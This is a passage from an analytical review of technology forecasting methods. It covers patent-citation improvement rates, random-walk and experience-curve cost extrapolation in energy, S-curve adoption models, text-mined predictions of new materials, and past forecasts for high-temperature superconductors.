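| Fuel cells | 14.4% | 21.4% | Kilowatts per dollar, 1970–1996 |
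| Capacitors | 14.6% | 8.8% | Energy per kilogram, 1970–2005 |
| Flywheels | 9.0% | 11.8% | Energy per kilogram, 1975–2003 |
| Superconductors | 9.5% | 11.3% | Critical temperature, 1970–1995 |
| Magnetic materials | 4.8% | 17.9% | Energy per unit volume, 1917–2008 |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3% | 12.4% | Base pairs per dollar, 1970–2004 |
| Hybrid corn | 1.2% | 4.8% | Bushels per acre, 1996–2015 |

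All six energy estimates are within a factor of two of the actual rates, but guessing 15% for each would have been slightly more accurate on average. The estimates also get the order of the six largely wrong, placing capacitors second from last when they improved fastest. The method can show that batteries improve more slowly than computer chips, but it would have been very little help to an investor choosing between energy technologies.

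Errors of this size also compound. After twenty years, solar panels would deliver 6.7 times as many watts per dollar at the measured rate, but 25 times as many at the estimated rate.

An improvement rate is weak evidence about which technology will succeed. Fuel cells have a higher rate than batteries in both columns, yet batteries beat them in laptops and cars. The two measured rates also aren't comparable, since one is for power per dollar and the other for energy per kilogram. Singh told MIT News, in *A comprehensive study of technological change* (2021), that "technologies that improve faster win the market". Benson and Magee say that a much faster technology will almost always win eventually, but a slower one can stay ahead for decades if it starts far enough in front, and k doesn't measure the starting point.

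The two materials domains show that an estimate's apparent accuracy depends on what the measured rate summarises. The estimate for superconductors is very close to the measured rate, but that rate comes from a straight line drawn through a sudden jump. Critical temperatures rose slowly until 1986, then shot up within months when physicists discovered ceramic superconductors. This series fits steady exponential growth worse than any of the others, and a rate of 9.5% would have been too high for almost every year except those of the jump. For magnetic materials, the estimate is nearly four times the measured rate. Over twenty years, it implies a 36-fold improvement, compared with 2.6-fold at the measured rate.

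The estimated rate of improvement for genome sequencing depends heavily on how the domain is defined. Benson and Magee defined it narrowly, using two US subclasses and one international class, and found 3,990 patents, of which about 74% were relevant. Even for this set, the centrality estimate of 12.4% is less than half the measured rate. Singh and colleagues sorted nearly all US patents into domains automatically. Their domain for enzymes and genetics is much broader, and its estimated rate is 5.6%. The cost of sequencing a given amount of DNA halves every 2.4 years at the measured rate, but would take 12 years to halve at 5.6%.

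The 5.6% estimate for "enzymes and genetics" isn't exactly wrong, because nobody has measured how fast that category improves. It is hard to see how anyone could, since the category covers many jobs and a technological domain is supposed to do only one. But someone who wants a forecast for sequencing and looks up the nearest category could easily take 5.6% as the answer. The same risk applies to any fast-moving speciality inside a slow-moving field, and such specialities are often what forecasters most want to find.

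### Corn yields and a change in patenting

Hybrid corn was not among the 28 domains used to develop the earlier equations, so Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017) could use it as a new test of them in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*. Corn suits this test unusually well because a corn patent normally covers a single variety and reports its yield beside those of rival varieties. They combined these yields with results from field trials run by universities in Illinois, Ohio and Kentucky, and found that yields had grown by 1.2 to 2.4% a year.

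They then applied the 2015 equation and the intermediate version of the centrality method to several sets of patents. About half the patents in the relevant class cover inbred lines, the self-pollinated parents that breeders cross to make hybrids, so the sets included hybrids alone, inbreds alone, and the two together.

| Patents used | 2015 equation, filed to 2005 | 2015 equation, filed to 2013 | Centrality version, filed to 2005 | Centrality version, filed to 2013 |
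|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrids | −1.5% | 51% | 1.5% | 2,850% |
| Inbreds | −1.6% | 7.8% | 16.6% | 26.7% |
| Both | −1.5% | 25% | 4.3% | 16.2% |

Only one of the twelve estimates falls in the measured range. A k of 2,850% would multiply corn yields by more than two trillion in one year.

Patenting practice had changed, while the corn kept improving slowly. Companies filed about 200 hybrid patents a year from 2008, up from about 50. The average patent cited about two others before 1998 and about nine after 2003. Pioneer and Monsanto held three-quarters of the patents, and many of the citations were to a company's own earlier work. Among Pioneer varieties tested in Kentucky, 84% of the citations came from other Pioneer patents. None of the hybrid patents filed by 2005 was highly cited, so the variable for growth in highly cited patents was zero. The variable was no longer zero in the later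 data, and the estimate rose enormously because the formula multiplies that variable by about ten in an exponent.

Barry and colleagues conclude that the centrality version is valid when it uses patents on hybrids filed before patenting practice changed in 2008. However, they already knew the right answer when they made that judgement. A forecaster in 2013 with no yield data would have had little reason to discard the newest patents or to prefer hybrids to inbreds.

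The final version of the method is much more stable. It drops the variable for growth in highly cited patents and compares each patent with the randomised networks, which should correct for some changes in citing habits. Its estimate of 4.8% for hybrid corn is still four times the measured rate in the group's data, even though hybrid corn is now one of the 30 domains in the regression.

The study also used 70 individual corn patents to check whether better inventions receive more citations. Patents on varieties with higher yields relative to their rivals received more citations in total, but not in the first three years, the period the 2015 equation uses.

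### The ten-year forecasts

In 2015, MIT News reported that the group had predicted improvement rates for 11 emerging technologies over the next ten years. Benson and Magee (2016) published the figures in *Using Enhanced Patent Data for Future-Oriented Technology Analysis*, along with estimates for four technologies whose rates had already been measured. The ten years covered by the predictions are now over.

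| Technology | Forecast rate | Implied change in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning | 76% | 2,000 times better |
| Digital representation, including virtual reality | 70% | 1,100 times |
| Information security | 45% | 94 times |
| Computing with artificial neural networks | 41% | 59 times |
| Water purification by reverse osmosis | 39% | 51 times |
| Brain scanning | 39% | 49 times |
| Remote flight control | 30% | 20 times |
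| Robotics | 25% | 12 times |
| Gas purification | 3% | 1.4 times |
| Nuclear fusion | −10% | 64% worse |
| Food engineering | −11% | 66% worse |

Most of these forecasts are hard to score because they don't come with a performance measure. Benson and Magee admit that it is difficult to imagine an objective way to measure how well the digital world represents the real one. They see it as an advantage that their method can estimate rates where nobody has data, but without data, nobody can show that those rates are wrong.

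For water purification, Benson and Magee suggest measuring the amount of clean water produced per kilowatt-hour or per dollar. Their forecast of a 51-fold improvement was already impossible on the first measure when they made it. Extracting a cubic metre of fresh water from seawater takes at least roughly one kilowatt-hour under the laws of thermodynamics, and good plants already used only three or four, so no technology could have made them 51 times more efficient. Energy is also a large part of the cost of desalination, so better purification alone could not have made the water 51 times cheaper. Benson and Magee nevertheless called continued improvement at the estimated rate "a relatively safe bet". Only 63% of the patents in their set for this domain were relevant, below their own minimum of 65%.

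The forecast for online learning seems to have failed too. Online courses have improved since 2015, but it is hard to think of any useful measure on which they are 2,000 times better.

Benson and Magee interpret the negative rates as slow improvement, below about 5% a year. In fusion, this is consistent with progress in tokamaks but not in laser fusion. The record energy from tokamaks, which confine hot gas in a magnetic ring, roughly tripled between 1997 and 2023, or about 4% a year. The record from laser fusion at the US National Ignition Facility rose more than a hundredfold between 2014 and 2022. The forecast covered both in a single domain, so these records can be used either to support or to dispute it.

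The most extreme forecasts applied the equation outside the range in which anyone had tested it, which was a reason to doubt them from the start. In the 28 domains used to fit the equation, patents received between 1.8 and 4.6 citations on average in their first three years. The average was 6.6 for online learning, 5.9 for digital representation, and about 1.5 for both fusion and food engineering.

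### Rates for every technology

Singh and colleagues then estimated improvement rates for 1,757 domains, which cover 97% of US patents. According to MIT News, rates in the published version range from 2% a year for hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for certain information-exchange systems. More than 80% of the domains improve by less than 25% a year, and those improving faster than computer chips mostly rely on software and algorithms. The estimates are useful for showing where patents cite central inventions, but they are much less certain as forecasts because the 30 domains with measured rates cover less than 15% of US patents.

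The top of the range is especially doubtful. A rate of 216% requires an average centrality of about 0.9, and no measured domain is above 0.78. The formula already overestimates at 0.78, where it gives 102% a year for electronic computation and the measured rate is 33%. Singh also says that people have rarely, if ever, measured performance in software or clinical medicine over long periods. Without such measurements, nobody can tell how far off the estimates are in the fields where they are highest.

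Singh and colleagues found almost no relationship between a domain's size and its estimated rate of improvement across the 1,757 domains (R² = 0.024). This agrees with the 2015 result on patent counts but adds less evidence than it seems to, because the rates are estimated from patents. It shows only that the patents cited by large domains are no more central than those cited by small ones.

Singh and colleagues also introduced some leakage by using the updated patent classes, because an analyst in 1990 didn't have those classes and could not have assembled the same domains. The effect on the estimates may be small, since reclassifying a patent doesn't change what it cites. It is probably largest for new fields, which may have had no class of their own until they succeeded.

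Forecasting the amount of research avoids many of these difficulties because the patent record itself contains the outcome. *Technological Interdependencies Predict Innovation Dynamics* (Pichler, Lafond and Farmer, 2020) used citation links between technologies to predict the rate of innovation in each one, measured by patents. Its forecasts were on average 20% better than those of a reasonable baseline, a simpler time-series model that ignored the links. However, they predicted how much inventors would patent rather than how fast their inventions would improve.

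Other researchers already treat the MIT rates as an indicator of innovation, including in *Dynamic Structures of Knowledge Production* (2025), a study of hydrogen technologies. Magee and his colleagues have founded a company, TechNext, to develop the method and have applied for a patent on it. They or their co-authors also did both the 30-domain validation and the hybrid-corn study, so an independent audit against post-2015 performance data would be very valuable.

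## Extrapolating measured costs in energy

When a technology's cost has been recorded for years, a forecaster can extrapolate from that record without using papers or patents. Bibliometric forecasts of improvement have to beat this baseline. Energy is a good field for testing it because the records are long and costs have changed very differently from one technology to another. After inflation, the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. The price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no long-term trend, and electricity from US nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive.

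### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond turned the idea into a model that also estimates how large its errors will be. If y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change. It is about −0.10 for solar modules, so their cost falls by roughly 10% a year. The last term, n(t), is that year's random shock, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K.

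The forecaster averages the yearly changes over the last m years and extends that average from the latest cost. The intermediate costs cancel out, so the estimated drift depends only on the first and last costs in the window. Earlier studies usually fitted a straight line to the logarithms of cost, which implies that a cost below the line will return to it. In a random walk, a drop in cost is permanent, so the next forecast starts from the new cost. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially a few years ahead.

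For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error in y is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The second comes from misjudging the drift. Overestimating the drift by one percentage point a year makes the forecast ten points off after ten years, so this error grows in proportion to τ and its square in proportion to τ². A longer window gives a better estimate of the drift, which is why m is in the denominator. With a five-year window, the two terms are equal five years ahead, and 20 years ahead the second is four times as large.

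For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, a K of 0.15 and a 2013 price of $0.82 a watt. Their figures give this forecast for 2024, 11 years ahead:

- The median price is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 11), or $0.27.
- The expected squared error is 0.15² × (11 + 121/33), or 0.33. Its square root is 0.57.
- A 95% range extends 1.96 × 0.57 either side of the median on the logarithmic scale. This means dividing and multiplying $0.27 by about 3.1, which gives $0.09 to $0.84.

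In 2024 Chinese factories were selling solar modules for roughly $0.10 a watt, or about $0.08 in 2013 dollars. Extrapolating the trend correctly predicted a decline, but the price fell much further than the median forecast, to just below the forecast range. This was partly because a glut had many manufacturers selling at a loss.

The range is too narrow because the simple formula treats each year's shock as independent, when a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by carrying over a fraction θ of each year's shock into the next year. With their preferred θ of 0.63, the expected squared error almost doubles and the range for 2024 becomes $0.06 to $1.24, which includes the actual price. Carrying over shocks also raises the chance that modules will be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013, from about 1% to 5%.

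The model can also compare technologies. Suppose a rival costs a third as much as solar and isn't getting any cheaper. Solar then has an even chance of being cheaper after 11 years (ln 3 ÷ 0.10). This forecast covers only cost and is a poor guide to which technology people will buy. Module prices also exclude installation, land and storage.

### How the predicted errors compared with the real ones

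Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They based each forecast on only five yearly changes in cost so that even short records would produce many tests. This allowed 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the actual squared errors were about twice as large as the simple version implied. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors closely matched the actual ones from three to 20 years ahead and were slightly too low for the first two years. Longer windows reduced the errors, as expected if each technology's drift is fairly steady.

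The match is less impressive than it sounds, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to produce it. When they estimated θ from the cost records themselves, they got about 0.25, which a statistical test rejected as too low to explain the errors. The higher θ may be compensating for something else that makes the forecasts worse, such as drifts that change over time. Farmer and Lafond say their records are too short to show whether the model is correctly specified. The answer may not matter much to someone who only wants realistic error bars.

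The sample is also less varied than the count of 8,212 forecasts suggests. The number of forecasts from a record rises with roughly the square of its length, so US milk, with 79 years of data, supplies about a third of them. Farmer and Lafond found that weighting every technology equally made no qualitative difference to the results. The mix of technologies is harder to correct for. Of the 53, 39 are chemicals or metals, most with records that end by the early 1970s, and only four generate electricity.

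Farmer and Lafond used the full records to identify and drop 13 technologies that hadn't improved. This introduced some leakage, because a forecaster partway through the records would not have known which technologies would go on to show a clear improvement. The hindcasts therefore measure how large the errors are for technologies that do get cheaper, but not how often a promising early trend does not last.

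### Adding production to the forecast

In 1936 Theodore Wright studied the cost of making aircraft and found that it fell by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubled. This regularity is called an experience curve, or Wright's law:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^ω.

For solar modules, ω is about −0.38. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38), or 0.77, so it falls by 23%.

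*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasts to compare six formulas for falling costs on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a steady exponential fall over time did almost as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) then added random-walk shocks to Wright's law, so that the change in log cost each year is ω times the change in log cumulative production, plus a shock. On 51 products, this version did only slightly better than the time trend, even though the test gave it a large advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew all future production.

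The two methods agree because cumulative production usually grows exponentially. It is a running total, so one year of unusually high or low production changes it little. The logarithm of cumulative solar production rose by about 0.318 a year, and 0.38 × 0.318 is 0.121, which is also the yearly fall in log cost in the same data. When cumulative production grows this steadily, using it adds little to a forecast based on time alone.

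Treating future production as known leaves out the error in forecasting it. Suppose a forecaster has exactly the right ω for solar modules but expects cumulative production to grow at half its actual logarithmic rate. The forecast price after ten years will be 55% of the starting price, while the actual price will be 30%. Energy modellers have repeatedly made this kind of error by underestimating how fast the world would install solar panels. In practice, the time trend is therefore probably at least as good as the experience curve for predicting cost in a given year. Forecasts of AI from computing power have the same weakness when they treat future computing power as known.

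The test also can't show what happens when growth slows, because production of nearly all the products in it was still growing. If cumulative solar production grew by only 2% a year, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by less than 1% a year, while the time trend would still predict a fall of about 11%. Forecasts for mature technologies depend heavily on which is right, and hindcasts on growing ones provide little evidence about that.

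Experience curves are still useful to governments because they relate costs to production, which governments can pay to increase, rather than to time. But this only helps if increasing production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this, and falling costs probably cause some of the increase in production, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. The study's data also come from published experience curves, which are more likely to cover products that fit the pattern.

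Analysts must also decide what counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, found that forecasts can differ materially even when they all use the same percentage fall in cost per doubling of experience. The results depend on whether experience in one country is assumed to lower costs in another, and whether different designs and components share a single curve.

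### Forecasts checked against later costs

The strongest evidence for extrapolating cost trends in energy is how badly the alternatives did. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had produced them with the large energy-and-economy models that inform climate policy.

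| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after ten years, starting from $100 |
|---|---|
| 2.6%, the average projection | $77 |
| 6%, faster than any projection | $54 |
| 10%, the approximate long-run trend | $35 |
| 15%, what happened | $20 |

The trend was too pessimistic, but every projection was worse. One cause was that modellers often assumed costs could not fall below a set "floor", and actual costs repeatedly did. The modellers call these figures projections rather than forecasts because they describe what would happen under certain policies. The record is still poor, because policymakers need cost estimates and these models supplied them.

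Way and colleagues also cite a 2010 forecast in which Farmer and a co-author used Wright's law to predict the cost of solar power in 2020. It was far more accurate than the models' projections from the time, but it is only one forecast, about a technology already known for getting cheaper.

Their own hindcasts covered solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate, but their ranges were wide because the cost record was short and erratic, so the ranges at least showed that the forecasts were uncertain. These hindcasts again used actual production figures from after each forecast date.

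Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert forecasts with trend-based ones more directly. For six energy technologies, they took probability ranges for future costs that researchers had collected from experts, and produced their own ranges with four methods based on time or installed capacity. They then checked both sets against actual costs in 2019, up to ten years after the forecasts.

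The trend methods' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The trend methods' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre linked to the study. Both approaches' medians were too high for five of the six. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are not independent, and together they are closer to one test of the methods than to six.

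Wind-power experts surveyed in 2015 made the same mistake. Their low estimates of future costs were meant to have a 10% chance that actual costs would be that low or lower. By 2019–20, the costs of both onshore and offshore wind were below even those estimates, according to Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory. Extending the long-term trend would also have overestimated onshore costs. Berkeley Lab estimates that they fell by 35 to 46% per doubling of production over those five years, two to four times the long-term rate.

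Batteries are a more recent case. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025), a study of electric trucks, cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts in which battery packs reached about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. The study recommends experience curves instead, and combines a 28% fall in cost per doubling of production with production growth of 60% a year to forecast $27 in 2050. But going from $100 to $27 takes only four doublings, and at 60% annual growth production doubles about every 18 months, so the two trends would reach $27 around 2030. The 2050 figure makes sense only if production growth slows a lot, so the forecast depends mostly on an assumption about production.

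*Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic. But it would be risky to assume that costs always fall faster than the trend. In Farmer and Lafond's wider sample, progress at long horizons was on average slightly slower than forecast, although the difference was statistically detectable only beyond 11 years. The energy audits also mostly cover a single period in which governments subsidised these technologies and Chinese factories expanded enormously.

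Much of this evidence also comes from one group of researchers, since Farmer, Lafond or Way co-wrote all the main tests of trend methods described here. Replication by researchers with no stake in the methods would help, though this overlap is no reason to dismiss the tests.

### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Way and colleagues report that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Oil and gas companies have become much better at finding and extracting fuel, but they have also used up the most accessible deposits, and the two effects have roughly cancelled out. Carbon capture has been in commercial use for about 50 years without getting any cheaper.

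Nuclear power is the clearest failure. In Farmer and Lafond's 20-year record, its cost rose by about 0.13 a year on the logarithmic scale, fast enough to double in a little over five years. For several decades, experts' forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. Someone who extended the cost record would at least have predicted an increase, because that method doesn't assume progress. However, Farmer and Lafond dropped nuclear power, so their hindcasts don't show how accurate such a forecast would have been.

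Forecasters need a long record to tell which group a technology belongs to. The standard error of the estimated drift is K/√m for m years of data. With solar's K of 0.15, it is almost seven percentage points a year after five years, so even a true fall of 10% a year could easily be noise. After 33 years, it is below three points. Fast-improving technologies also have more erratic costs. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K is typically about 0.10 for a technology whose costs fall by 10% a year and about 0.40 for one with a drift of −0.50.

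Other sources of information are therefore most valuable for new technologies, which have little or no cost record. One option is to infer rates from patents. The estimate for solar panels was off by 6.6 points, about the error to expect from five years of prices. Another is to ask experts about the technology's design instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who had experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. They converted the ratings into a range of likely experience curves, using older technologies with similar features. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. That is encouraging, but wide ranges overlap easily, and the experts already knew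 how these technologies had turned out when they rated them.

### S-curves for adoption

Since cost may depend on production, some forecasters want to predict how quickly people will adopt a technology. S-curves did badly on early counts of papers, but they may suit adoption better. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) identifies a fault in how analysts fit the curves, then defends using them for energy adoption.

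Standard fitting tends to put an S-curve's ceiling too low, sometimes even after adoption has covered 30% of the curve. When adoption is growing fast, one slow year can look like the approach of the ceiling and lower the estimate. In the hindcasts on papers, the worst S-curve forecasts were far too high, but both errors come from treating noise as a trend. Wagenvoort corrects the low estimates by simulating many artificial histories, measuring how far the fitted ceilings fall below the true ones, and adjusting the real estimate to match.

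Wagenvoort also compiled 120 histories of technology adoption, some going back centuries. An asymmetric S-curve fit them better than the usual symmetric one, and a single degree of asymmetry worked well for all of them. The forecasting method starts from these regularities and updates them with each technology's own data. A forecaster with only a few years of data can therefore rely partly on what happened to other technologies, which wasn't possible with the S-curves fitted separately to each category of papers. In hindcasts, the resulting probability ranges were well calibrated.

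Adoption data have other advantages over document counts. Once every household has a refrigerator, most sales are replacements, so growth has a physical limit, and a forecaster can estimate it by counting households. Nothing comparable limits the number of papers on refrigeration. Solar generation measured in kilowatt-hours also does not change when a database adds journals or a company changes its patent strategy, and it is what energy planners want to predict.

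The ceiling is much less certain for something as widely useful as electricity. Wagenvoort's median forecast is that solar panels will supply about 80 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, roughly as much as all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90% range is 13 to 470 petawatt-hours, and reaching the top of it would require the world to use almost six times as much useful energy as it does now. The method's median for wind is only about 5 petawatt-hours, below the level in many climate scenarios, so the method is not optimistic about every renewable technology.

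The 120 histories also leave out many failures, because Wagenvoort's selection rules required data covering a complete S-curve. Good calibration on these histories shows that the method can forecast technologies that go on to fill their market, but not that it can recognise those that will stall early. Nuclear energy grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar and wind power have recently, and then levelled off. Its costs rose as it grew, while those of solar and wind have been falling. A curve fitted only to energy production would not have shown that difference.

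## Predicting discoveries in materials from the research literature

A technology has no cost record until there is something to sell. Materials scientists have to choose which compounds to test much earlier, when they know of tens of thousands and can test only a few for any given use. Some have tried to make this choice by computer, using the text of published research. They want to predict which line of work will succeed, and patent citations were little help with that.

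### How text becomes a ranking

The best-known attempt was a search for new thermoelectrics, materials that turn a temperature difference into electricity. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, collected about 3.3 million abstracts and kept the 1.5 million that dealt with inorganic materials. They then used a program called Word2vec to give each word and chemical formula a vector, here a list of 200 numbers. Word2vec adjusts each word's vector to predict the words that appear within eight places of it, so words with similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. Although the program has no built-in knowledge of chemistry, the five formulas with vectors closest to that of LiCoO2, a common battery cathode material, were all other battery cathode materials.

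The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With two numbers instead of 200, if "thermoelectric" were (3, 4), a material at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and one at (4, −3) would score 0.

The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Train the vectors only on abstracts from before a cut-off year.
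2. Discard every material that has already appeared in the same abstract as "thermoelectric" or a related term.
3. Rank the remaining materials by their closeness to "thermoelectric" and keep the top 50.
4. Count how many of the 50 appear with one of those terms in later abstracts.

A material can rank highly as a possible thermoelectric even if it has never appeared beside the word "thermoelectric". CsAgGa2Se4 ranked highly because abstracts linked it to terms such as "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which often appear near "thermoelectric" too. However, the method can rank only materials that somebody has already written about. Physics World's *Text mining could help in the rational design of new materials* lists predictions about materials not yet in the literature as a direction for future work. The term for the use must also be common enough to get its own vector. "Topological insulator"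 was too rare until 2011, so the method could not have made forecasts for that use any earlier.

### What counts as a hit

Tshitoyan and colleagues ran the hindcast with 18 cut-off years, from 2001 to 2018. On average, researchers studied the top 50 picks as thermoelectrics within five years at eight times the rate for random materials from the same abstracts. The advantage fell to three times when the comparison used only materials with a computed bandgap, an electronic property that most thermoelectrics need. The results were similar for solar-cell materials, ferroelectrics and topological insulators.

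Random choice is a very weak baseline, since no chemist picks compounds at random. A chemist would also do more than check for a bandgap, so a threefold advantage over that check doesn't show that the method beats an expert. The actual hit rate is also hard to infer from the ratios. If researchers went on to study 2% of random materials, they would study 16% of the method's picks, or eight out of 50.

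Three of the top five picks from abstracts published before 2009 were later reported as thermoelectrics. CuGaTe2, one of the best thermoelectrics known, was first reported as one in 2012. ReS2 and CdIn2Te4 were reported as promising eight or nine years after the method would first have picked them. Nobody had studied the other two by 2019. One contains toxic mercury, and the other contains expensive samarium and indium.

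CuGaTe2, ReS2 and CdIn2Te4 count equally in the hindcast, because a hit means only that a material's name appeared in an abstract with a word such as "thermoelectric". The abstract might report a poor result, or a calculation about an untested material. The hindcast therefore tests only whether researchers will study a material, not whether it will work or whether people will use it.

Tshitoyan and colleagues also made two checks that come closer to testing whether the picks work. The standard measure of a thermoelectric is

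zT = S²σT / κ,

where S is the voltage produced per degree of temperature difference, σ is electrical conductivity, T is temperature and κ is thermal conductivity. Physicists can estimate S²σ, called the power factor, by computer. The top ten picks with computed values had an average power factor 3.6 times that of the candidates as a whole and 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics. This is encouraging, but the power factor leaves out κ, and a material that conducts heat too well makes a poor thermoelectric. The computed values are also rough, with a rank correlation of only 0.31 with laboratory measurements.

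The text-based ranking did better against laboratory measurements, with a correlation of 0.59 across 83 materials. But the abstracts could have included reports of those same measurements, so this wasn't a forecast. In commercial use, thermoelectric devices still rely mostly on bismuth telluride, which researchers identified in the 1950s.

Some of the materials counted as unstudied had already been studied. Tshitoyan and colleagues searched by hand for the top 150 picks from their full set of abstracts and found that 48 had appeared as thermoelectrics in papers outside that set. This supports the ranking, since other scientists had independently chosen the same materials, but it also means that some hits in the hindcast may already have been known at the cut-off date. The team removed the known materials they found and published the next 50 picks, which amounts to an advance forecast. It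 will be hard to score fairly, since researchers may test a material because it is on the list.

### Forecasting the scientists

ReS2 rose sharply in the ranking in 2015, around the time another layered material, SnSe, set a record for thermoelectric performance. This suggests the ranking partly reflects what scientists are excited about. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) made forecasts by modelling the scientists directly.

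Their program takes random walks through the literature. It starts from a property, picks a random paper that mentions it, picks a random material or author from that paper, moves to another paper with the same material or author, and so on. The walks often connect a property to a material when many researchers have worked on both or have co-authors who did. The program then treats each walk as a sentence and calculates vectors from it, much as Word2vec does.

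Given only papers from before 2001, walks that included authors roughly doubled the share of top 50 picks that proved correct by 2018, compared with Tshitoyan and colleagues' word vectors. This held for thermoelectrics, ferroelectrics and solar-cell materials. Modelling authors explained only part of the gain, because walks that moved only between materials and properties still did substantially better than the word vectors, and for solar cells they were competitive with the full version. Which materials appear in the same papers is therefore a better baseline than random choice, and the word vectors don't beat it. Knowing who the authors are helps most when there are few papers on the subject.

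Sourati and Evans also measured the overlap between researchers who study a property and those who study a material. If 200 researchers have recently written about the property, 100 about the material and 30 about both, the overlap is 30 out of 270, or 11%. Researchers tended to publish discoveries sooner for materials with more overlap. The program could also predict who would make the discoveries. Of the 50 authors it ranked highest for thermoelectrics and for ferroelectrics, an average of 40% published a discovery a year later.

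How well a compound works as a thermoelectric doesn't depend on who has heard of it, so if information about researchers improves the forecast, the forecast must partly predict what they will choose to study. This is useful to a funder who wants to know where a field is heading (others have made similar forecasts of which AI research topics will be linked next), but a laboratory looking for the best material may instead want to know which compounds will perform well.

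Sourati and Evans tested this by reversing the method to look for plausible materials that few experts would think of. Researchers were much less likely to report these materials later, but their average scores on theoretical measures of merit held up, and for thermoelectrics the scores rose strikingly. A hindcast that counts later papers would treat most of these picks as failures. But it is too early to call them missed opportunities. The thermoelectrics were scored on computed power factor, which is only a rough guide to laboratory results. Researchers may also have avoided some of the materials for good reasons that the scores ignore, such as cost or toxicity.

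### High-temperature superconductors after the boom

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The older ones need liquid helium, at about 4 kelvin (4 degrees above absolute zero). Some of the ceramics behind the 1986 jump in critical temperatures work above 77 kelvin, so liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper, can cool them. According to *Mapping High-Temperature Superconductors*, publications on superconductivity surged after the discovery of these ceramics, peaked around 1990 and then fell to about half that level. A forecast that extended the growth of the late 1980s would soon have overestimated even the amount of research.

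Near the peak of interest in high-temperature superconductors, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published a fairly cautious forecast, *High-Temperature Superconductivity in Perspective* (1990), based on technical reviews and a survey of companies. The Office expected magnetic sensors and simple microwave devices within five years and wide commercial use in 10 to 20. It expected electronics and defence to benefit first, then medicine and industry, with uses in electric power and transport more than 15 years away if they were feasible at all. The American companies surveyed expected to sell their first products in 1992 on average, and the Japanese companies in 2000.

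Market projections were far more optimistic. The Christian Science Monitor's *High-Temperature Superconductors Foster New Industry* reported in 1994 that the industry could be worth $8 billion to $12 billion by 2000. It also quoted the founder of a superconducting-magnet company, who thought $60 billion to $90 billion was possible by 2010. BCC Research's *Superconductors* (2010) put 2010 sales of all superconducting products, old and new, at nearly $2 billion. Almost all of this was magnets, with electrical equipment at $23.5 million and electronics at $8 million. The founder's lower figure was about 30 times too high, even counting the older technology.

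A consortium of European superconductor companies later projected a $45 billion market for 2020, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Conectus releases recent market survey for global and European superconductivity markets*. BCC Research's *Superconductors* (2020) estimated the actual figure at about $5.7 billion.

In 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment was right to be cautious about using high-temperature superconductors for electric power. Idaho National Laboratory's *High Temperature Superconductors* (2026) still puts them at level 6 on a nine-level scale of readiness for the grid, and Molodyk and Larbalestier (2023), in *The prospects of high-temperature superconductors*, identify cost as the barrier to widespread use. But the office's chapter *Applications of Superconductivity* rated them "unlikely" for fusion reactor magnets, which became their main use.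 Scott-Mearns (2025), in *3 Key Insights*, reported from a session with the head of a manufacturer that fusion was taking more than 70% of production by 2025.

The reasoning behind the 1990 rating was sensible, since cheaper cooling would hardly matter when cooling the magnets accounts for less than 1% of a fusion plant's construction cost. However, the new materials also tolerate stronger magnetic fields. Berkeley Lab's *Advanced Fusion Magnets* explains that a reactor's potential power output per unit of volume rises with the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field multiplies that output by 16. The forecasters had concentrated on the property that made the discovery famous, but tolerance of strong fields turned out to matter more for fusion. They did warn that the main uses might be impossible to foresee, as hospital scanners had been for the older superconductors. Fusion is still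 an experimental use, since no fusion plant sells electricity.

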